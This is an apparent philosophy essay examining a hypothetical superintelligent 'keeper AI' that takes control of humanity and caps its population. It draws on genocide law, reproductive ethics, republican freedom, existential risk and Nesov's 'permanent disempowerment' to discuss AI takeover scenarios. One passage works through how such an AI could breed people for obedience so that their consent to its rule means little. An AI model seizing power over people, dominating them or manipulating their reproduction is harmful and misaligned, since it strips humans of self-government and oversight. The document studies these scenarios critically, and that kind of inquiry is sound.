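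The intent to destroy is hard to prove. Croatia accused Serbia of genocide before the International Court of Justice, partly over sexual violence. Opinio Juris' *Sexual and Reproductive Violence as Genocide in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) explains that the claim under Article II(d) failed because Croatia had not shown that the attackers meant to prevent births. If all the evidence is circumstantial, the court accepts genocidal intent only when no other inference is reasonable. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argues that this approach is designed to make findings of genocide rare.

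On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found a state guilty of genocide for the first time, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). Local authorities in Myanmar had limited many Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, to two children and required them to get permission to marry. The court's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) examines restrictions on marriage and births as well as the army's killings and expulsions in 2017.

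Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, reports in *World court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya Muslims* (2026) that the judges used policies designed to restrict Rohingya reproduction as evidence. They also found that soldiers used sexual violence to undermine women's ability and willingness to have children. But the judges also had evidence of mass executions and hundreds of burned villages, so the case does not show that a birth limit alone would prove an intent to destroy a group.

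A keeper AI that held every people at its present size would not intend to destroy any of them. The question would be harder if it cut humanity to ten thousand, because it would want humans to last but know that most of the world's peoples would disappear. To find genocide, courts have generally required destruction to be the aim and not just a foreseen result. Deen-Racsmány (2026) notes in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* that both sides in the Myanmar case accepted this dominant interpretation. Some scholars, including Alexander Greenawalt, have argued that knowing the result should sometimes be enough.

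Under the usual interpretation of the Genocide Convention, an AI that reduced every people in the same proportion would probably not be committing genocide, because it would not be targeting any of them as such. It probably would be committing genocide if it preserved one people and stopped births among the others because of who they were. The drafters were thinking of rulers who attack particular groups, and humanity as a whole is not one of the groups they listed. A plan to shrink all of humanity could therefore be a terrible wrong without meeting the definition of genocide.

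Enforced sterilisation is a separate crime that does not require intent to destroy a group. Under the 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, it is a crime against humanity when it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. But the court's official guide to the crimes it tries excludes birth control whose effects are not permanent. An AI that made everyone infertile until it gave them permission to conceive might avoid this definition too.

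### How strong the right to have children is

The American law professor John Robertson defended a strong right to reproduce in *Children of Choice* (1994). He argued that control over whether to have children is central to a person's identity, dignity and sense of meaning, so people should be free to decide unless someone can show that their choice would do substantial harm. This is a negative right, meaning that it protects people from interference but does not oblige anyone to pay for their children or fertility treatment.

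An AI that made people infertile would violate this right unless it could show that more births would do serious harm. An AI that gave humanity a fixed budget and did not interfere with births might respect the right, even if large families went hungry. Robertson's reasons apply much more strongly to a first child than to a fifth, since someone who has four children has not missed out on being a parent. His argument could therefore support a nearly absolute right to have one child and a weaker right to have more.

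In "Begetting, Bearing, and Rearing" (1979), the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people have a right to have a child only if they have or make a feasible plan for someone to bring it up adequately. They need not raise the child themselves, because adoptive parents or other willing people could do so.

O'Neill's condition doesn't limit parents to a fixed number of children. A couple who could bring up nine children well would be entitled to nine, and if an AI supplied food, housing and care to everyone, almost anyone would meet the condition. It would start to exclude people only if supplies ran short or the AI withheld them. An AI could make it impossible to bring up unlicensed children by refusing to feed them, but it could hardly use its own refusal as proof that their parents had no right to have them.

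### The case for limits, and replies to it

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, published seven months after the Tehran conference, Garrett Hardin attacked an earlier UN statement that decisions about family size must rest with the family alone. Where everyone pays for other people's children, he proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. He compared it to taxes and parking fines, which people dislike but accept because they would be worse off if everyone could ignore them.

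In *One child*, Sarah Conly argues that nobody has a right to more than one child if the additional children would together do serious harm to others. People may need to be parents to live a decent life, she reasons, but one child is enough to make someone a parent. She rejects forced abortion and sterilisation, and prefers education, free contraception and financial incentives, with fines if those are not enough.

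Many parents would reply that a second child gives them something the first does not, such as a sibling for their first child or a larger family. Conly can answer that wanting something badly does not create a right to it. But that is also true of wanting a first child, so her argument depends on the claim that one child meets a need that a second does not.

Her factual premise has also weakened. When she wrote, the UN expected the world's population to reach about 11 billion in 2100 and keep growing, but its newest projection has the population already falling by then.

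The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that coercion was not needed even where birth rates were high. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility fell from 2.8 to 2.0 children per woman in China. In the Indian state of Kerala, which had no compulsory limit and where most women could read, it fell from 3.0 to 1.8. Kerala shows that fertility can fall that fast without a birth limit, though one well-educated state can't show what would have happened in China without its limit.

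Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, challenged Hardin's view of shared resources in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She described Swiss pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems that local people had managed for centuries. In the systems that lasted, most of the people who had to follow the rules could help change them. Managing a pasture is much easier than agreeing on family size, but Ostrom's cases still support one part of Hardin's remedy, the requirement that the people affected agree to the coercion. A keeper AI that imposed a cap without asking anyone would not meet that requirement.

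### Why a good ruler might also need a cap

These replies work well for the present century, but Hardin also argued more generally that a finite world can support only a finite population. Growth must therefore eventually average zero, even if people settle space, and if births do not fall, deaths will have to rise.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that the current combination of rising incomes and low birth rates may be temporary, since groups that want many children could eventually outgrow the rest. Digital minds would make the problem far more urgent because they could copy themselves in minutes, so their population could use up new wealth almost as soon as it appeared. When many powers compete, none can solve this alone, because a power that limits its own reproduction loses ground to its rivals. Bostrom thought a single decision-making body for the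 whole world, which he calls a singleton, could limit reproduction.

He returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where AI has gone well and technology can do almost anything. Even there, people can stay rich in the long run only if the population does not grow faster than the economy.

Bostrom's argument shows that growth must stop, but not that anyone has to stop it by force. If people keep choosing small families, no rule is necessary. Even if a rule were needed, it might have to prevent few births. If women would average 2.2 children by choice and resources allowed 2.1, the rule would have to prevent about one birth in 22.

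Still, an elected world government or a well-meaning AI might one day need a cap, so a cap alone does not show that a ruler is misaligned. The absence of a cap does not show that a ruler is benevolent either, since an AI that wants more people than would be born by choice would not need one. The timing and size of the limit would be better evidence. A well-meaning AI that controlled the Sun could wait centuries before limiting births, and it would have little reason to stop at ten thousand people.

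### Whether people could change the limit

No government has everyone's consent to its laws. People who voted against a birth limit would still have to obey it if it passed, and so would people born after it passed. But voters have a chance to change their minds, as Indians did in 1977 when they voted out the government behind the sterilisation drive.

The philosopher Philip Pettit builds his theory of freedom on this kind of power. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. In Pettit's theory, a law can restrict people without dominating them if they can contest it and have some real chance of changing it. A birth limit in a working democracy could meet this test, at least if it also protected minorities who wanted large families.

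*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the theory to AI. It begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", because they are free to run and play only while their owners allow it. Kind owners also routinely have their cats neutered, often for good reasons, and the cats have no say.

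Sparrow considers several ways an AI might avoid being a master. It could interfere only for people's own good, but a benevolent dictator could do that and still be a master. It could ask people what they wanted and do it, but they would have no way to stop it if it ignored them, whereas citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a human government. In his view, even an AI that was certain never to want to harm people would dominate them as long as it had the power to harm them. He doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence incapable of acting against human interests.

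He is criticizing friendly AI, so his objection applies at least as strongly to a keeper AI, which is not friendly. His argument also implies, oddly, that people under a keeper AI would be dominated even if it let them have as many children as they liked, because it could withdraw that permission at any time. A cap would take away some of their choices, but they would be unfree without it too.

Some philosophers object that if the mere ability to interfere destroys freedom, as this kind of argument assumes, then nobody has ever been free. Thomas Simpson pointed out in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) that even in a good democracy, enough citizens could band together and oppress the rest. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival theory, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, people living under an AI that would almost certainly never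 restrict births could be about as free to have children as people are now.

This reply does show that domination is not all that matters. A woman who has three children because an AI lets her is much freer in practice than a woman it refuses a first child. But a keeper AI is more dangerous than a hostile majority, because an AI with decisive power would need no allies. A majority has to organise and hold together, which gives its opponents time to resist or win over some of its members.

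People would also find it hard to judge how likely an AI was to interfere, because its own makers would have failed to understand its goals. Sparrow wants these dangers to persuade people not to build such an AI. He accepts that people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, and most people probably would if the only alternative were extinction.

### Whether scarcity is the real reason

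Suppose a keeper AI has capped humanity at ten thousand people who all live to 80, and couples would like 2.8 children on average. If the AI lifted the cap and everyone had as many children as they wanted, at around age 30, the population would reach roughly 25,000 after a century. At 10 kilowatts each, the extra 15,000 people would use 150 megawatts, which is about what a small power station produces and less than a billionth of a billionth of the Sun's output.

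Those births would do no obvious harm to anyone already alive, so Robertson would see no grounds for preventing them. O'Neill's condition would be easy to meet, and Conly's argument would not apply, because it depends on extra children doing harm. The AI would lose a tiny amount of energy that it wanted for something else. If that loss justified a limit, almost any preference of a powerful ruler would justify one too.

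If the AI set aside only enough for ten thousand people, more births would make everyone poorer, and people would have good reasons to limit births for one another's sake. But the AI couldn't cite this shortage to justify a limit, because it would have created the shortage itself. Someone who takes nearly everything a family owns can't then cite the family's poverty as a reason for it to have fewer children. The comparison isn't exact, because humanity never had the use of the Sun's whole output, though it did have the Earth.

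The two populations with the same two-child rule differ in who made it, but whether the rule is justified also depends on whether resources are scarce. If there is plenty for everyone, the rule that passed by vote is wrong too, because it denies people children for no good reason. If there is real scarcity that the AI did not cause, its rule may be the same one that people would have chosen. They would then have reason to follow it, but also to object that they were never asked and could not change it.

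A couple refused a third child might care little about the AI's purpose, but that purpose would affect whether the limit was later raised. An AI that limits births so that everyone has enough should raise the limit if people learn to live on half the energy. An AI that simply wants ten thousand humans would keep the limit and use the saved energy for something else.

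## What a permanent cap would mean for humanity's future

Over thousands of years, a permanent cap would mostly affect people who were never born, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a loss to anyone.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Humanity has recovered from plagues and world wars that killed tens of millions of people. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes such disasters from those that would allow no recovery. It defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second kind of outcome can occur without any deaths.

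Two of Bostrom's four types of existential disaster leave people alive. In a "crunch", human life continues but people can never develop into posthumans, beings with much greater abilities than ours. In a "shriek", they do develop, but achieve only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. One example he gives is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals. A keeper AI that froze human technology would cause a crunch. If it instead gave ten thousand people better minds and thousand-year lives but capped the population at that number, the result would be closer to a shriek.

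The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but may lose most of what they could have become. Ord similarly thinks that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be a catastrophe if humanity could have gone much further.

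Neither definition mentions births. A cap meets them only if it takes away most of what humanity could have achieved, a threshold Ord deliberately leaves vague. If an AI took half of the reachable galaxies and left people the rest, Convergence Analysis would not call the loss existential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives an example much closer to a cap, in which climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction.

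It also matters whose potential counts. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create, and a keeper AI might be one. Greaves argues that a takeover need not be a catastrophe if the AI creates many beings with good lives, even if it feels nothing itself. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Jan Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), suggested that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, and compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. But aristocrats lost power to other people with much the same needs, whereas a misaligned AI might fill the galaxies with machinery that benefits nobody.

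### How many lives a cap allows

A population held at one million, with 80-year lives, would total 12.5 trillion people over a billion years, roughly as long as the Earth may stay habitable. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born so far, so the capped population would produce about a hundred times as many.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives much larger figures for a humanity that spreads through the universe. His lower estimate is 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans, rising to 10⁵⁴ years if most future people were digital minds.

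| Future | Years of human life | Lives of 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand people for a billion years | 10¹³ | 125 billion |
| A million people for a billion years | 10¹⁵ | 12.5 trillion |
| Eight billion people for a billion years | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ |
| Settled universe, biological humans | 10³⁴ | about 10³² |
| Settled universe, digital minds | 10⁵⁴ | about 10⁵² |

The million people would have 1/10^19 of the life in Bostrom's smaller estimate for a settled universe. With a cap of eight billion, the fraction would still be less than 1/10^15. These comparisons assume that humans could have settled distant galaxies and that nobody else was already there.

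### Comparing a cap with extinction

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. If every life is about equally good, a permanent cap is, on this view, far closer in value to extinction than to free expansion.

In a well-known argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors could rebuild and go on to have a very long history. Under a permanent cap, survivors could still have that long history, but they could never rebuild their numbers.

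With Bostrom's smaller figure, someone who cared only about the expected total would give up a guaranteed billion years under the cap for any gamble with better than a one in 10¹⁹ chance of a settled universe, even if it almost always ended in extinction. Many people would see that as a reason to reject the total view, or at least to stop multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. On the total view, 12.5 trillion good lives are still much better than none, but if the AI made people miserable, a smaller cap or no people at all would be better.

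On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, so people who are never born lose nothing. One commenter on Convergence Analysis's post on definitions, who had written papers on the subject, criticised the usual idea of existential risk for placing value on "imaginary lives". On this view, the main victims of a cap are people who want children and can't have them. An AI that killed everyone would do far more harm than a cap. One that let everyone live out their lives but allowed no births would wrong more people than a cap, but in the same way.

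A person-affecting view has trouble explaining how the original decision to impose a cap wronged later generations. The cap changes which couples meet and when they have children, so almost nobody born more than a century or two after it began would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, they can't say that the original decision made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A woman in the year 5000 can still object to the AI refusing her a child, because lifting the cap at that point would be better for her.

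Other philosophers, such as Johann Frick in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argue that humanity has a value that gives people reason to preserve it, apart from any benefit to the individuals who will live. If that is right, a capped population large enough to survive indefinitely would preserve a value that extinction would destroy, and a settled universe would not be trillions of times better. A keeper AI with an existence preference would agree with much of this. But people who value humanity may be thinking of a species that governs itself and makes discoveries, and humanity could survive under a cap without doing either.

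On all three views, a comfortable capped future can be better than a massacre. On the total view it is still close in value to extinction, while on the other two it can be much closer to freedom.

### Comfortable but permanently powerless

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that humanity will probably survive and live well but never regain control. People treat farm animals badly because the cheapest way to produce meat and eggs causes suffering. A superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no similar reason to mistreat them. If it cared about them even slightly, it could make their lives as good as their share of its resources allowed, because planning and running a good society would use only a small part of that share.

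On this account, people lose room to grow. Nesov counts about four billion galaxies that humanity could still reach. With only a tiny share of them, no human mind could ever grow to match the strongest AIs, because how much a mind can compute depends on how much matter it has. Long after the last stars have burned out, resources will also run down, and a civilisation with a small share would have to shrink or end sooner.

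He puts the chance of extinction at about 20% and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe at about 2%. He gives perhaps another 1% to futures that distort human life in ways people would reject on reflection, even allowing for limited resources. That leaves about 77% for comfortable disempowerment.

A cap of ten thousand people would probably belong in his 1%. In the future he considers likely, people have a fixed budget of resources, and nobody needs to restrict births within it. That budget could be huge. A billionth of four billion galaxies is four galaxies, and a billionth of Bostrom's 10³⁴ years of life is 10²⁵ years, ten billion times as many as a population of a million would live in a billion years. On the total view, a limit on population could therefore be far worse than a limit on resources, even though both leave the AI in charge.

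*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by Bales, distinguishes three kinds of powerlessness. People are disenfranchised if they lose their influence over where civilisation goes, dominated if AIs hold illegitimate power over them, and incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives for themselves. Nesov expects people to be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. A strict cap would also partly incapacitate the people it kept from having families.

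Readers of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raised several objections:

- An AI would have to value humans by just the right amount. If it valued them slightly less, it would use their resources for something else, and if it valued them slightly more, it would give them a real share of power.
- An AI trained on human writing might treat people as humans have treated indigenous peoples and inconvenient species.
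- An AI in a hurry might turn the Earth into computers before it had a cheap way to save anyone.
- Humans would not get to choose what counted as their existence, which might mean no more than brain scans in storage.

Nesov accepted that everything depends on AIs being at least slightly on humanity's side. He replied to the objection about haste that even a very stingy AI could restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He acknowledged that everyone now alive would die in that scenario, so it is little comfort on a person-affecting view.

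The objection that an AI would need to care about humans by just the right amount is weaker than it looks, because if keeping humans takes almost none of its resources, its concern for them could vary a great deal and still lead it to keep them without sharing power. The objection about what counts as existence is harder to answer. Nesov's case that life would be good assumes that the AI wants people to live by their own standards, but it could instead want them to exist in a form or number that it had chosen.

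Nesov also uses the size of the possible loss to argue against building such an AI soon. *The Precipice* estimates that the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in five billion of humanity's potential out of reach each year. Waiting a thousand years to build a superintelligence safely would therefore lose about a five-millionth of that potential, while permanent disempowerment could lose nearly all of it. People who hope that AI will cure their own diseases have a better reason to hurry, since they would die long before such a delay ended.

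### Living for those who come after

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how people would feel if they knew they would live to a normal age but the Earth would be destroyed 30 days after they died. In a second version, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people don't die early but can't have children, so humanity slowly dies out. He conjectures that many people would fall into apathy or despair.

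Some projects would lose their point. A researcher might not start work on a cancer treatment that will take 50 years. Scheffler thinks the loss would spread to art, scholarship and perhaps even ordinary pleasures, because people see their own lives as part of a history that continues. He concludes that the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival. Harry Frankfurt, replying in the same book, thought that friendship, music and many other things would keep their value even if no one came after us.

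A cap avoids the situation Scheffler describes, because new people keep being born. His argument doesn't require each generation to be larger than the last. Medieval masons began cathedrals that they knew only their descendants would finish, when populations grew slowly and sometimes shrank. Scheffler is also writing mainly about strangers, so people who never had children could still draw meaning from the generations that followed.

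Still, ten thousand people could not carry on everything that people now care about. A poet who writes in Tamil works for future readers of Tamil, and a rabbi who teaches in a small town works for future generations of Jews. If the AI kept too few people to sustain their language or religion, they would face something like the childless future of *The Children of Men* within their own community, even though humanity as a whole went on.

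Guaranteeing future generations would also not give people much to do. They could finish a symphony cycle, tend a garden or argue about Plato, but they could not complete the struggle for self-government, and an AI might cure cancer before they could help. A small future population could sustain many private and artistic projects, but the AI's control would hamper projects that aim to improve the world, however many people it allowed.

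### Fewer people to have ideas

The economist Charles Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), connects the number of people to the growth of knowledge. People discover ideas, and new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In a simplified form of his model, knowledge A grows at the rate

g = αN/A^β

Here N is the population, α measures how productive people are at research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the population shrinks at a steady rate, knowledge never grows past a fixed limit. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

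Suppose knowledge now grows 1% a year and β is 3, close to an estimate for the United States that Jones, Nicholas Bloom and others published in 2020. If the population shrank by 1% a year, knowledge would level off at about 1.6 times its present amount. With a constant population, it would keep growing, but ever more slowly. It would double after about 230 years and reach four times its present amount after about 2,100. If the population were one million instead of eight billion and the same share of people did research, the first doubling would take about 1.9 million years.

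Most of this would not apply to technology under a keeper AI, because the AI could do the research itself. People would have better medicine and physics than they could ever have discovered alone, if the AI shared them. If it kept its discoveries secret, the slow growth Jones describes would apply to whatever people could work out without it.

Population size would still matter for things that people value partly because another human made them. If one child in a million is born with a rare gift for music, about 130 such children are born every year at present. Under a cap of a million people there would be one every 80 years, and under a cap of ten thousand, one every 8,000 years. An AI might compose better music than any of them, but it could not tell people from its own experience what being human was like. Over a billion years a population of a million would still produce more than 12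 million such musicians, so a cap of that size would mostly spread human achievement over a longer time, though people living in any one century would notice how rarely something new appeared.

### What people might become

The animal breeders' equation that Collins and Page applied to fertility also shows how fast an AI could breed people for obedience. The change per generation is the trait's heritability multiplied by the difference between the average parent and the average person. If obedience followed a bell curve and the AI allowed only the more obedient half of the population to have children, the average parent would be 0.8 standard deviations more obedient than the average person. With a heritability of 0.3, each generation would be 0.24 standard deviations more obedient than the last. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the average person would be more obedient than 99%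 of people were at the start.

A slower change could go unnoticed. If the parents were only 0.05 standard deviations more obedient than average, the shift would take 3,000 years to reach 1.5 standard deviations, and the average person would then be more obedient than about 93% of the original population. Real traits would change slightly less steadily, because selection reduces the variation it depends on. An AI that could edit embryos could make the same change without waiting for selection.

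Free reproduction changes people too. Bostrom considered whether lower birth rates among intellectually talented people might eventually make humanity less intelligent but more fertile. He set this aside because IQ scores had been rising and evolution is slow compared with technology. But a cap might affect people for a million years, so the slowness of evolution is less reassuring in their case. A rule that gave every couple two children would remove most of the advantage that people who want large families have now, and choosing parents by lottery would also keep the AI from favouring particular traits.

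Breeding for obedience would weaken one of the few protections people had left. If almost everyone eventually approved of the cap, their approval would be weak evidence that it was good for them, because the AI would have chosen parents likely to have children who approved of it.

### Depending on one keeper

The 12.5 trillion lives depend on the AI keeping humans for a billion years. If there were a one in a thousand chance each century that it stopped, humanity would last about 100,000 years on average. In that time, a population of a million would produce only 1.25 billion lives, fewer than the number of people alive today. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need the risk to be no more than about one in 14 million per century.

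An AI's goals might shift as it rebuilt itself, a rival might replace it, or it might sell its humans to a buyer who treated them differently. Nesov expects that capable AIs could prevent unintended changes in their own goals and those of their successors, in which case even a slight concern for humans could last indefinitely. Such stability is plausible for a machine that can copy itself exactly and check the copies. But an AI with stable goals could still lose its reason to keep humans, for example once it had learned all it wanted to know about them.

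Free humans also face risks, including some that could kill everyone. But if free humans spread to many stars, one disaster would be unlikely to reach them all, whereas a keeper AI could end every human settlement at once with a single decision. Raising the cap from ten thousand to a billion would not reduce that risk. A higher cap would help more if the AI broke down, because a larger population would be more likely to include people who could grow food and deliver babies without it.

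### What would make a cap reversible

Greaves imagines a totalitarian world government that will last until humanity dies out unless people overthrow it, which they have about a 1% chance of doing. She thinks this takeover should count as an existential catastrophe because it makes a good future so much less likely. It would destroy none of humanity's potential if potential meant the best future still possible, so she argues for measuring the loss in expected value instead.

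A cap with a 1% chance of ending would still be a catastrophe by the same reasoning. But on the total view, that 1% chance would be worth far more than the rest of the capped future. A 1% chance of 10³⁴ years of life has an expected value of 10³² years, compared with 10¹⁵ years for a million people who stay capped for a billion years. So on the total view, a cap is nearly as bad as extinction only if it is permanent. Someone who holds that view should care less about the size of the cap than about whether anyone could ever lift it.

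If the cap were lifted, the number of people would recover quickly. At 2% growth a year, a million people would become eight billion in about 450 years, and ten thousand would take about 680. Frozen embryos or stored genomes could restore lost genetic diversity. Recordings could help people revive a language, though probably not all the habits and jokes that went with it. Traits that the AI had bred into people would be harder to undo, partly because the people who had them might not want to lose them.

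Humans would also lose little space during a temporary cap. At the rate Ord gives, the expansion of the universe would put only about two-millionths of what they could have reached out of reach in 10,000 years. The AI's own expansion would be a much greater problem. If the AI had converted every reachable galaxy to other uses by the time it lifted the cap, people could have as many children as they liked but would run out of room after a few thousand years of growth. A reversible cap therefore requires some resources that nobody uses in the meantime. Setting aside one reachable galaxy in a billion would still leave humans four galaxies.

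For the cap to end, someone must also have both the power to lift it and a reason to do so. An AI that merely saw no need for more humans might agree to lift it in exchange for something it valued slightly, but people would have nothing to offer an AI that wanted exactly ten thousand humans. People could ask the AI to promise an end date, but only another AI of similar strength could make it keep the promise.
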